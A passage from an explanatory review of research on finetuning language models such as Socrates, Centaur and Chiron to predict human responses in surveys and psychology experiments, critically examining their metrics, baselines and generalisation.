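This probably overstates what training achieved, because 0.125 looks too high for the same reason as the ceiling of 0.090 discussed earlier. If the limit were 0.02, training would have closed only 29% of the gap.

On a seven-point question, a distance of 0.151 means that simulated answers would have to move by an average of 0.9 points to reproduce the human distribution. The gloomy headline in the first section moved the mean by only 0.6 points. Socrates could still predict such an effect if it made the same error in both conditions, because the errors would cancel when one mean was subtracted from the other. If the errors differed, the difference between them could easily be larger than the effect.

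Each score comes from a single training run, so the tiny difference between the two finetuned models (0.151 and 0.153) means little. The held-out studies come from the same programme as the training studies and use the same kind of sample, so experiments from elsewhere could be harder to predict.

### Why one abstract has 26% and the other 36%

The abstract of Kolluri and colleagues' paper has two versions with different figures. The preprint version says Socrates-Qwen improved on its starting model by 26% and outperformed GPT-4o by 13%, and both numbers agree with the table above. The version on the conference proceedings website instead gives 36% and 15%, which match no row of the published results.

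For the second pair of numbers, at least one of the baselines must have been different too, because no single score for Socrates fits both percentages. A 36% improvement on Qwen's 0.205 would require a distance of 0.131, while a 15% lead over GPT-4o's 0.174 would require 0.148.

The most likely explanation is that the website kept the abstract of an earlier draft. The *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) refers to a project website "linked in the abstract". That link appears in the version of the abstract with 26% but not in the one with 36%. This evidence is circumstantial, and nobody seems to have published a correction, but the reported distances support 26%, so that is the figure to cite.

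### Better distributions, worse guesses about individuals

The training improved the models' predicted distributions but made the models worse at predicting each participant's answer. The next table shows individual accuracy on the 40 unseen studies. A uniform guess scores 61.2%.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning, direct answer | 72.9% | 70.3% | 72.9% |
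| Supervised finetuning on answers | – | 69.1% | 69.5% |
| Supervised finetuning on reasoning and answers | – | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| DPO | – | 72.6% | 74.0% |

For Qwen, supervised finetuning lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while DPO raised it by 1.1 points. But supervised finetuning was far better than DPO for predicting distributions. This is the conflict described earlier between improving accuracy and matching distributions.

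Kolluri and colleagues suggest that DPO does well on individuals because its training pairs contrast people with different traits. That may be part of the reason, but DPO also tends to narrow a model's answers, which by itself raises this kind of accuracy. Scoring the median of each model's predicted distribution for a person, instead of a single random draw, could separate the two effects, because a model would then gain nothing just from being less varied.

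Training on written reasoning gave the lowest accuracy in this test, and its distributions were worse than those from training on the answers alone. For Qwen, the distance was 0.164, almost the same as the untrained model's 0.166 when prompted to reason. The researchers suggest that a stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o-mini might write more useful explanations.

### New conditions and new outcomes

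Researchers often have data on the topic they want to study next. For example, someone who works on political polarisation may already know how one message changes people's feelings about the opposing party. They might want to predict how a new message would change those feelings (a new condition), or how the same message would affect something else, such as confidence in government (a new outcome).

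Kolluri and colleagues simulated both situations with Llama-3-8B, using studies that had at least four conditions or outcomes. They trained on a random 75% of the conditions and tested on the rest, then did the same with outcomes.

| Method | Distance, new conditions | Distance, new outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| Supervised finetuning on answers | 0.077 | 0.125 |
| Supervised finetuning on reasoning and answers | 0.063 | 0.114 |
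| DPO | 0.208 | 0.225 |
| Uniform guess | 0.180 | 0.165 |

Training on reasoning and answers reduced the distance by 71% for new conditions and 49% for new outcomes. Both percentages are inflated because the untrained model was again worse than a uniform guess. Relative to the uniform guess, the reductions are 65% and 31%, compared with 25% for Llama on entirely new studies. With either baseline, data from the same study helps a great deal, and new conditions are much easier to predict than new outcomes.

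For new conditions, supervised finetuning on answers also raised individual accuracy, from 71.0% to 74.2%. A model that learns enough about a question can therefore improve on both accuracy and distribution. Written reasoning improved the distributions here, although it hurt performance on unseen studies. Perhaps the explanations only carry over well to familiar questions.

The researchers suggest that new conditions are easier for the model than new questions because language models can already predict how a change of condition affects people, but often get wrong how people answer a question in the first place. If the model has seen the question in training, it has learned the usual answers and only has to predict how the new condition shifts them. The researchers consider this useful because studies often test many conditions on the same outcome. One recent experiment tested 25 ways of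 reducing hostility between supporters of rival parties.

A model could also do well on a new condition by repeating what it learned from the others, because most of the answers to a question may be the same in every condition. For example, the response distributions for the two headlines in the first section are 0.10 apart, for an effect size of 0.36. If the effect size were 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small, and the whole distribution shifted in one direction, the distance would be about 0.055. A program that predicted no effect, by copying the weather headline's answers, would then beat the finetuned model's 0.063.

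The paper doesn't report how such a copying rule performs on the held-out conditions. Without that comparison, the 71% improvement is good evidence that the model learned how people answer these questions, but weak evidence that it learned how the conditions change those answers. New outcomes would be harder to predict under either explanation, because the model hasn't seen answers to the same question.

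Scoring the predicted treatment effects would show whether the Socrates models can predict them accurately. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states the general objection in its title. Ye and colleagues scored effect sizes separately from response distributions, and doing the same for Socrates would make its results easier to interpret.

### How many participants does the training need?

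Researchers often run a small pilot before paying for a full experiment, so Kolluri and colleagues also tested how well a model generalises from some participants to others. They held out half of the participants in the 170 training studies for testing. They drew training sets from the other half, ranging from 1% to 50% of all participants, and tested each model on the held-out participants and on the 40 unseen studies.

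In both tests, performance levelled off once the training data included about 10% of participants. With that much data, DPO raised accuracy on individual responses from 71% to 75% in the familiar studies. Supervised finetuning again predicted the distribution of responses better than DPO did. Adding reasoning improved those predictions further on the familiar studies but made little difference on the new ones.

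Ten per cent of participants is about 190 people per study, or 32,000 across the 170 studies, and the model learned from all of them together. A research group with a single pilot would have far less data, although it could start from a published Socrates model and train it further.

Such a group could also simply use the pilot results as the forecast. Ten per cent of SocSci210 is about 48 answers for each combination of condition and question. On the five-point item used earlier, the shares in a random sample of 48 people would typically differ from the population shares by about 0.04, which is hard to beat. Kolluri and colleagues compared their models with each other and with GPT-4o, but not with the pilot answers, which is the standard that Huang and colleagues set for their survey method.

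The researchers attribute the levelling-off to the small size of their models and expect that Llama models with 70 or 405 billion parameters would keep improving. Another possibility is that more participants from the same studies add little new information. The thousandth person's rating of how worried they are about the economy helps the model estimate the distribution of answers to that question, but not to other questions. In that case, anyone planning a larger dataset would gain more from adding new studies than new participants. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it varied the number of participants while keeping the same 170 studies.

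### Did training make the models fairer to different groups?

SocSci210 records traits such as age, income and party, so Kolluri and colleagues could calculate the finetuned Llama model's Wasserstein distance on the unseen studies separately for each group. The distance fell by 28.5% on average. It fell for every group, by amounts ranging from 9% for people who lean towards the Democrats to 70% for people with incomes below $5,000.

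The paper also reports a 10.6% reduction in demographic parity difference, the gap between the groups that a model predicts best and worst. If the distance were 0.15 for one age group and 0.20 for another, with the rest in between, the parity difference for age would be 0.05.

The reduction is hard to reconcile with the distances that they list for the individual groups. For most traits, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups grew:

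| Trait | Gap before finetuning | Gap after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.123 | 0.157 |
| Type of housing | 0.046 | 0.097 |
| Marital status | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| Political ideology | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| Party | 0.021 | 0.017 |

The gaps grew because predictions often improved most for the groups that the model already predicted well. For people with incomes below $5,000, the distance fell from 0.131 to 0.040. For those in the worst-predicted income bracket, around $150,000 to $175,000, it fell only from 0.254 to 0.196. The 10.6% may come from a different way of calculating or averaging the gaps. Until that is clear, it is safer to conclude that finetuning improved predictions for every group without making them more equal across groups.

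Even a correct parity difference is a limited measure of bias. It is zero for a model that is equally wrong about everyone. It also depends on group size, because a small group's recorded answers are noisy and even a perfect model would appear to fit them badly. This could explain part of the large gap for housing, where the worst-predicted group is people who live in boats, vans and similar vehicles.

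The measure also covers only one trait at a time, so a model might predict the answers of women and of older people well but be wrong about older women. Because the measure compares answers under each condition separately, it can't show whether a model can predict that a message will persuade one group and put off another. An experimenter who wants to choose a message for a particular audience would need to test that directly.

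## What do models learn from choices made in psychology laboratories?

Participants in the Socrates training data typically read one text and answered a few questions. In psychology laboratories, participants often make a long series of choices, seeing the result of each before making the next. Centaur was trained on such choices, and it predicts a new participant's next choice better than almost all of the specialised models psychologists have built. Critics argue that it does this largely by continuing patterns in the person's earlier choices, and that it makes little use of information about the task. If so, it would forecast new experiments poorly, because they have no earlier choices to continue.

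### Psych-101 and Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., 2025) describes Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, or about 178 choices per person. The team selected experiments with public trial-by-trial data that they could write out as text without losing much information. Many are bandit tasks, in which a participant chooses repeatedly between options that pay out at different, unknown rates. Others involve gambles, memory, learning to sort objects into categories, or planning several steps ahead.

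In the 2023 forerunner to Centaur, Binz and Schulz trained only a new final layer and covered two kinds of decision task. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with low-rank adapters, on all 160 experiments. They stopped after one pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting.

For the choice cₜ on trial t, Centaur computes

p(cₜ | instructions, everything shown so far, feedback so far, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁).

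A participant's earlier choices serve as the traits x from the first section. Psych-101 contains little information about participants' age, personality or background, so their past behaviour is the main evidence of what they are like. The model can make different predictions for two participants who face the same gamble if only one of them has been cautious so far.

### New participants and new tasks

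Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%. They also tested on experiments absent from the training data. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

| Test | Centaur | Llama without finetuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
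| Changed task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

On new participants, Centaur's score is equivalent to giving each response they made a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur did better than the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments where the two could be compared.

A cognitive model is a short formula with a few adjustable numbers. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a common choice for bandit tasks, each option has a value V, which moves towards the reward r after every choice:

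V ← V + α(r − V).

The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the option's value. α sets how fast a person learns, and β sets how consistently they pick the better option. Suppose two options both start at 0.5, α is 0.5 and β is 2.5. A reward of 1 then raises the chosen option's value to 0.75 and the probability of choosing it again to 65%.

Binz and colleagues fitted one α and one β to all the training participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts cognitive models at a disadvantage, because researchers usually fit them to some of each person's trials and test them on the rest. Centaur can adjust its predictions when the transcript shows that someone learns slowly, but a formula with the same α and β for everyone can't. Part of Centaur's lead may therefore come from adapting to the individual,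 and the lead might shrink against cognitive models that also adapt.

The new cover story was for a planning experiment called the two-step task. In the training version, participants pick one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one, and then trade with an alien for treasure. In the new version, which Peters (2025) reproduces in *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 18*, a musician takes one of two magic carpets to a mountain and plays the flute to a genie for gold coins. Centaur kept its lead with the new story, so that lead doesn't depend on the vocabulary of the training text.

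The changed task was a bandit with three options, which falls between the two-option bandits and those with more than three options in Psych-101. The cognitive model kept its parameters from a two-option task and scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 for uniform guessing. Comparison with such a weak baseline makes Centaur look better than it should, so its improvement over Llama is a fairer measure of what its training added.

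The result for logical reasoning is harder to interpret. The items were based on the American law school admission test, whose questions have five options. A uniform guess among five options would score 1.61, so if every response was such a choice, Centaur's score of 1.65 was slightly worse than guessing. The data may include other responses with more possible answers, in which case 1.65 could be good. Comparing Centaur with Llama doesn't settle which is the case. Binz and colleagues also tested both models on six other experiments, on topics such as moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur beat Llama in all six, and significantly in five.

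Later work measured Centaur's transfer more broadly. On the new tasks in Psych-201, Centaur outperformed its base model by an average effect size of d = 0.28. This gain was twice as large as the loss that the same group found from training models to reason.

Centaur did less well on SimBench, where Hu and colleagues report a score of 8.54, compared with 16.56 for the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model and 1.2 for the base version. This is probably because Centaur learned to continue one person's session, mostly in learning and decision tasks, and SimBench questions don't include a session to continue. The instruction-tuned model also had the advantage of stating percentages. Training on laboratory choices seems to have taught Centaur something about survey-style questions, but less than ordinary instruction tuning did.

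### How much comes from earlier choices?

People are creatures of habit, so their earlier choices say a lot about the next one. Suppose a participant repeats the previous choice 80% of the time. A program that gives a repeat a probability of 80%, and uses no other information, has a negative log-likelihood of

−(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.50.

That is better than the cognitive models' average of 0.56 on Psych-101, although the program contains nothing about the task.

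Xie and Zhu (2025) suspected that Centaur works in a similar way. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, they separated the choice history from the task information. Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models without the task information. In other tasks, it underperformed when they removed the choice history.

Binz and colleagues had found something similar in their noise-ceiling analysis, which covered one experiment on gambles and one on choices between money now and more money later. Centaur's predictions were better than the estimated ceiling, because standard estimates don't account for patterns across a session. When the team showed Centaur each choice on its own, it only matched the cognitive models and reached about half of the ceiling. In these two experiments, its lead over the cognitive models therefore came from information in the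 rest of the session.

Using a participant's earlier choices in the session can be reasonable. A person who has turned down five risky gambles will probably turn down the sixth, and a good forecaster would take that into account. In a bandit task, past choices and rewards are most of the available information. The objection is strong if Centaur ignores what the participant sees and relies only on the sequence of key presses.

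Liu and Ding (2025) looked for such behaviour in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* They took the four tasks on which Centaur fits people best and altered the prompts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the choices.
- They replaced the instructions with a misleading one, which said to answer J every time, whatever the rest of the text contained.

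When the instructions were missing or misleading, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks and an unmodified Llama model on two. When it was given only the choices, it beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The choices-only result supports the second half of that conclusion for two tasks. The misleading instruction is a weaker test, because the transcript below it still showed a real participant who plainly wasn't pressing J every time. Someone asked to guess that participant's next key would also disregard the instruction after a few trials. Removing the instructions has a similar problem, because the trials reveal the task. In one of the four tasks, for example, participants decide whether to plant trees, and the feedback after they reject a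 tree includes the points it would have earned.

The unaltered prompt also gave significantly better predictions than each of the three altered versions in every task. Centaur therefore uses the information that Liu and Ding removed, even though it can beat the cognitive models without some of it.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026) notes that Liu and Ding didn't address Centaur's success with held-out participants. But that success doesn't refute the objection, because new participants in an experiment the model was trained on have the same habits as the old ones. A model that had learned only those habits would predict the new participants' choices well too.

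### Masking what participants saw

Four tasks are too few to show what a model does in general. Oh and Gobet, in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026), tested eight models of their own, which they had trained on Psych-101 in the same way as Centaur, on 27 experiments. They divided the prompt into the instructions I, the stimuli S (what the participant saw, including on the current trial), the feedback F and the earlier choices C, so that the model predicts

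p(cₜ₊₁ | I, S₁, …, Sₜ₊₁, F₁, …, Fₜ, C₁, …, Cₜ).

They then removed these parts step by step. In the most informative version, they kept the layout of every trial but replaced the content with placeholders. In a category-learning task, for example, "a small white triangle" would become "a shape". They also cut the instructions down to a list of the permitted responses. A model that needed only the choices and the familiar layout should still do well.

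Oh and Gobet measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived. With k possible responses, a uniform guess has a negative log-likelihood of log k, and the retention is

R = (log k − NLL with altered prompt) / (log k − NLL with full prompt).

R is 1 if the alteration makes no difference and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. For example, with two options a guess scores 0.693. If a model scores 0.50 with the full prompt and 0.53 without the instructions, R is 0.163 / 0.193 = 0.84. The average results were:

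| Prompt | Retention |
|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and feedback masked, minimal instructions | −0.12 |
| Choice history and minimal instructions only | −0.26 |

Masking the stimuli and feedback caused 75.7% of the total loss across all three steps. The paper's abstract instead describes this figure as a share of learned information. Since the total loss was larger than the model's whole advantage over guessing, masking removed almost all of that advantage.

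The results show that these models' accuracy depends on more than the choice history and the layout of the trials. Removing the instructions lowers accuracy only slightly, as Liu and Ding found. Xie and Zhu's result for choice history holds in the two sequential tasks they examined, which are among the 27, but not on average across all 27.

A model that treated all responses as equally likely would score 0, so the models with negative scores must have made confident mistakes. "You see a shape" is unlike anything in their training text, and this unfamiliarity, rather than the missing information, probably explains some of the drop in scores. Oh and Gobet altered the prompts of models that had already been trained on full transcripts. To find out how well choice history alone can predict people's responses, researchers would need to train a separate model on histories and compare it with one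 trained on full transcripts.

They didn't run the test on Centaur itself. Its training data and method were nearly the same, so it probably responds similarly, but it is five times the size of their largest model.

A second test checked whether the models respond to the order of past trials only when order matters. In one experiment, participants repeatedly pick the odd one out of three objects. The triplets are independent, so shuffling the earlier ones should not affect the predictions, and after finetuning it barely did. In the other, participants choose between money now and more money later, and each offer depends on the previous answer, so order matters. Shuffling did change the predictions in this experiment. We would expect both results if the models had learned the structure of the tasks. However, there was only one experiment of each type, and shuffling the earlier triplets would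 also have no effect on a model that ignored them.

### Small models match large ones only on familiar experiments

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models in all, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On held-out participants from familiar experiments, size hardly mattered. Their reproduction of Centaur, averaged over 38 tasks, scored 0.524. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.513 and a Llama model with 1 billion scored 0.520, both with adapters of rank 64. (Centaur's published 0.44 is an average over responses, so it isn't comparable.)

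Models with higher-rank adapters needed fewer parameters to match Centaur. They needed 8 billion at rank 4 and 3 billion at rank 8, and from rank 32 upwards 0.6 billion were enough. Centaur has rank-8 adapters and stores its original weights at reduced precision, so some of its 70 billion parameters may only have compensated for these restrictions.

Large models kept their advantage on 18 new experiments from Psych-201. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in size lowered the negative log-likelihood.

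| Models | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before finetuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 after finetuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 before finetuning | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3 after finetuning | 0.026 | 0.172 |

After finetuning, small models predict responses in familiar experiments almost as well as large ones, because even a small model can learn how people behave in a task from thousands of examples. In a new experiment, a model has to rely more on what it learned in pretraining, and larger models learn more there.

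Only three of the fourteen finetuned models beat the best model without finetuning, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, on new experiments, though all fourteen beat it on familiar ones. The Qwen model scored 0.869 on the new experiments and 0.647 on the familiar ones. A researcher planning a new type of experiment might therefore do better with a large untuned base model than with a small model finetuned on Psych-101. More participants from the same experiments would probably not change this, since the gains from each doubling of the data were already shrinking.

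### Predicting the next choice and generating a session

In all of these tests, the model received a real participant's choices up to the current trial. To simulate a new experiment, it has to generate the whole session based on its own earlier choices instead of a participant's, so small errors can accumulate. Average negative log-likelihood does little to reveal this problem, because it mostly reflects the situations that people often get into. A model can score well and still predict choices poorly in rare situations, and once it has made an unusual choice, it may remain in situations that few people ever reach.

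Namazova and colleagues explain the danger with a bandit task in which one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds reverse after 50 trials. Suppose a participant picks the first option for 55 trials, notices the change, and picks the second for the other 45. A rule that gives a 95% probability to repeating the last choice predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first correctly, with an average negative log-likelihood of only 0.08. When the same rule generates its own choices from a random start, it switches about once every 20 trials, whatever the rewards. Over many simulated participants, each option would get half of the choices both before and after the reversal, so the simulations would not show the effect the experiment measures.

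Binz and colleagues tested Centaur in this way, with encouraging results. In the horizon task, participants choose between two options after four trials in which the experimenters decide for them. They then have either one free choice or six, and with six they can benefit from using some to explore. Centaur's simulated players earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, with almost the same standard deviation (2.89 and 2.90). The simulated players also explored uncertain options about as much as people do.

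The two-step task gave a more direct comparison of strategies. Suppose the musician takes carpet K, which usually flies to Pink Mountain, but the wind blows it to Blue Mountain, where a genie pays a gold coin. A player using a "model-free" strategy repeats what worked and takes K again, while a player using a "model-based" strategy plans ahead and switches to the other carpet, because it usually flies to Blue Mountain. Some people in the study mainly used one strategy, some mainly used the other, and some used a mixture. Centaur's simulated players showed the same two-peaked distribution. This is good evidence against variance collapse in that task, since a model that had learned only average behaviour would have produced a single peak in the middle.

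Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on three tasks and judged it less favourably. They sampled every choice from the model's own probabilities, at a temperature of 1, so their sampling settings didn't narrow its behaviour.

In the reversal task, Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama, but when it generated whole sessions it adapted to the reversal only weakly. In some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end, and in others it switched between the two seemingly at random. The instruction-tuned Llama model was worse at predicting choices but produced a more realistic reversal. The comparison data came from a Rescorla–Wagner model instead of people, so this result doesn't measure how far Centaur was from a human sample.

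The horizon task comparison did use human data. Centaur predicted people's next choice about as well as the cognitive model. When Centaur made its own choices, though, the number of remaining choices didn't affect its behaviour as it does in people, and its share of good choices didn't rise over the six free trials as theirs did. This finding is compatible with that of Binz and colleagues because the two teams looked at different things. A simulation can match people's total points and average level of exploration while getting the timing wrong. The timing matters more for forecasting the experiment's results, because the experiment is designed to measure how people change their behaviour when they have more choices left.

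The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in Centaur's training data. Participants work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur was worse than a specialised model at both prediction and generation. It kept to an old rule after the change, or abandoned the correct one, far more often than people do.

The masking tests by Oh and Gobet aren't evidence about these failures, because they too give the model a real participant's history. A model can use the stimuli and feedback in a human transcript well and still diverge from human behaviour when it has to generate the transcript itself.

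### Where people's limits don't apply

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Binz and colleagues never gave Centaur severe tests, meaning tests that a wrong model would probably fail. They report that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experiment is changed in simple ways or the instructions are absurd.

Their clearest example is memory for digits. Most people can repeat a list of about seven. Centaur predicted people's responses better than a cognitive model did when the lists were as long as those in the original data. But according to Peters's summary of the test, it could also recall lists of up to 64 digits perfectly, and when it failed it lost the whole list, whereas people usually forget some of the digits. Critics also found that Centaur has superhuman reaction times, according to a news report in Science (2025).

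*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) suggests a way to understand these results. It argues that Centaur does the same task in all 160 experiments, which is to continue a story about a participant rather than take part itself. A participant in a memory experiment has to remember the digits, while Centaur has the whole list in its prompt and only needs to copy it. Training on short lists taught it how often people make mistakes with short lists, but not that they make more with long ones.

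Centaur's forecasts are therefore least reliable when a new condition goes beyond the range of the training data, such as longer lists, higher stakes or tighter deadlines. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) examine the general problem in *Snake Oil or Panacea?* Across several behavioural studies, they found that predictions based on language models could collapse under new experimental conditions and sometimes even reverse the true relationship. Testing on held-out data from the same studies, which is the usual check, didn't reveal the problem. For example, if all the severe cases in a medical study had long descriptions and all the mild ones had short descriptions, a model could learn to predict severity from length. It would pass tests on held-out data from that study but fail on a mild case with a long description.

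Their work studies embedding-based regression, which fits a simple statistical model to the numbers that a language model computes from a text. Centaur's 2023 forerunner used a similar method, but Centaur adapts the language model itself, so the findings suggest that it may make similar errors but do not measure them. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their own models can extrapolate to conditions more extreme than those in Psych-101.

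### Good predictions without an explanation

Bowers and colleagues also object that successful prediction isn't explanation, and that psychologists mainly want explanations. In the two-step task, for example, Centaur reproduces the human mix of strategies, including planning. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that it computes the probability of each response in a single pass, without explicitly representing how likely each first choice is to lead to each place. A psychologist's model of planning would include those likelihoods, and an experiment could detect errors in them.

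Oh and Gobet accept that models of this kind explain nothing about how people choose. They propose using the models as noise-ceiling estimators, which show how much of people's behaviour in a task is predictable and therefore how much predictable behaviour a theory fails to capture.

Binz and colleagues had already tried this with an experiment in which people choose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They gave the transcripts to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and asked it to explain the choices. The model suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this rule scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule clearly missed some of the pattern in people's choices.

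The team then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had followed a better expert against the majority. A new formula that weighed both considerations together scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and unlike Centaur, it is something a psychologist can read.

This use depends on how the dispute about earlier choices is resolved. If Centaur's advantage in a task comes from people's tendency to repeat their earlier choices, a researcher who looks for the missing factor in the expert ratings won't find it there. Masking the ratings first would show whether the prediction depends on them. The method is also safest for the kinds of task in Psych-101, because most of Oh and Gobet's finetuned models were further from the human choices than a good base model on unfamiliar experiments. They would therefore have set the ceiling too low.

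## Can a model learn distributions from published averages alone?

Most articles report only the mean and standard deviation of the answers in each condition, and participants' individual answers are often not public. If a model could learn from these summaries, researchers could train it on many more experiments. Ye and colleagues tried this with Chiron, released in November 2026. Their software constructed virtual respondents whose answers reproduced the published figures, and they finetuned a language model on those answers. On held-out experiments, Chiron predicted means, standard deviations and effect sizes better than three frontier models. Their test can't show whether Chiron learned what share of people choose each answer.

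### What a mean and a standard deviation leave open

The five-point item used earlier has a mean of 3.70 and a standard deviation of 1.10. So do the other two distributions in this table:

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Answering 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| Peaks at 2 and 4 | 0% | 25% | 5% | 45% | 25% | 70% |
| Peaks at 3 and 5 | 3% | 2% | 56% | 0% | 39% | 39% |

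If 4 and 5 stand for agreement, about two thirds of the people in the top row agree with the statement, compared with 39% in the bottom row. The total variation distance between the two rows is 0.50, twice the distance between the human answers and a uniform guess.

For 100 people, 171 different sets of answers have exactly this mean and standard deviation. The shares for five options must add up to 100%, so four of them can vary freely. Fixing the mean and standard deviation reduces that to two, or to K − 3 for K options. For a yes/no question, the mean alone determines the whole distribution, and for three options the mean and standard deviation together do. But psychologists commonly use five or seven options, and many outcomes are averages of several ratings, which leaves even more of the distribution undetermined.

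The count of 171 already takes the limits of the scale into account. These limits can be quite informative, as *The dangers of using three-number summaries to estimate unknown standard deviations* (2026) illustrates with a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Existing methods estimated the standard deviation poorly from the median and quartiles alone, and generally did better when the limits were included.

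Researchers don't need the missing information to forecast an effect size for two separate groups, because Cohen's d and the t-test depend only on the means, standard deviations and group sizes. They do need it to predict how many people will agree or whether a message will split its audience.

### Constructing the virtual respondents

Ye and colleagues took their data from *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), which ran 156 experiments from psychology and management journals on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The dataset contains the experimental materials, the published human statistics and the models' answers. Ye and colleagues chose 78 studies that can be run entirely in text, without multi-round interaction. They used 63 of these, with 247 conditions, for training and held out the other 15 for testing.

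The models' answers would be poor training data as they stand. In two studies, GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to questions about ethical decisions, even after Cui and colleagues asked it to simulate people with different moral standards. The three models also produced significant effects in 68% to 83% of cases where the original study had found none.

Ye and colleagues' software corrects the answers in three steps:

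1. **Reweighting.** Each archived respondent is a complete set of answers to one study's questions. The software decides how many copies of each to include so that the group's statistics come as close as possible to the human ones. The group has the same size as the original, and no answer changes.
2. **Editing.** If the models never gave the extreme answers, no mixture of copies may reach the human standard deviation. The software works out how many respondents should have each possible score, then changes as few answers as it can to produce those scores.
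3. **Refinement across conditions.** The software runs the original study's analysis on the conditions together and adjusts the respondents until the effect sizes and significance tests also match.

Ye and colleagues summarise the procedure as

minimise D(Y, Q) subject to E(Y) ≤ ε,

where Q is the selected respondents' original answers and Y the edited ones. D is the fraction of answers that differ between them, E is the average gap between the group's statistics and the published ones, each divided by a number that puts them on a common scale, and ε is the gap that the researchers are willing to accept. Changing a 3 to a 1 costs the same as changing it to a 4, and reweighting costs nothing.

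Suppose the models answered the five-point item only with 3, 4 or 5. If the mean has to stay at 3.70, the most varied group that reweighting can produce has 65 threes and 35 fives, with a standard deviation of 0.95. To reach 1.10, the software has to change at least nine answers. One way is to turn nine of the threes into three 1s, two 2s and four 5s, which gives the bottom row of the table. That row matches both published figures, but nobody in it answers 4, the most common human answer.

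This is an extreme case, and a more varied pool of answers would usually give a better result. But anything about the virtual respondents that the published statistics don't determine comes from language models or from the editing. That includes how a respondent's answers to different questions are related, except where a published statistic depends on it.

The finished groups match the published statistics almost perfectly, with an average error in Cohen's d of 0.012 across the training studies. This shows the optimisation worked, but it isn't evidence that the virtual respondents resemble the real ones, because the software fitted them to those same statistics. A better check would be to construct respondents from only the means and standard deviations of experiments whose individual answers are public, such as those in SocSci210, and compare them with the real participants. Ye and colleagues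 don't report such a check.

### Training on virtual and real people

All virtual respondents in a condition share one prompt, which contains the scenario and the questions. Training with cross-entropy therefore fits the model to the share of the constructed group that gives each answer, as it would with real participants. The prompt includes no age, sex or other traits, so Chiron predicts the distribution for the whole group, p(y | c), and its simulated experiments don't show how different kinds of people would respond.

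Ye and colleagues started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and trained low-rank adapters on three tasks at once. The combined loss is

L = L_pred + 8 · L_meas + L_pop.

L_pop is the negative log-likelihood of the virtual respondents' answers. L_pred is the negative log-likelihood of what individual people said or did, mostly questionnaire answers, given other records of the same person. L_meas is the squared error in estimating psychological traits, such as extraversion, from a person's writing or answers.

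L_pred could help with distributions because it covers about a million answers, most of them from real people. The model can learn how people's answers spread over a rating scale, which might correct some of the odd distribution shapes that the virtual respondents inherited. It's harder to see how L_meas would help. A simulated experiment has no personal records from which to estimate traits, and the prompt puts the scenario where those records would normally go.

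Ye and colleagues report no results for a version of the model trained without one of the three tasks, so their results don't show how much the virtual respondents contributed, or whether training on them alone would have worked as well. The jointly trained model did predict individuals better than its rivals. Across 29 collections of questionnaires and personal writing, it predicted an average of 50.4% of withheld answers correctly, compared with 38.2% to 41.8% for the other models. But the Socrates results showed that a model can predict individuals more accurately without predicting distributions any better.

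### Results on fifteen held-out studies

For each of the 45 test conditions, Ye and colleagues used Chiron to simulate as many participants as the original condition had. They sampled at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, so the settings didn't narrow the distribution. They compared Chiron with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the Qwen model before finetuning.

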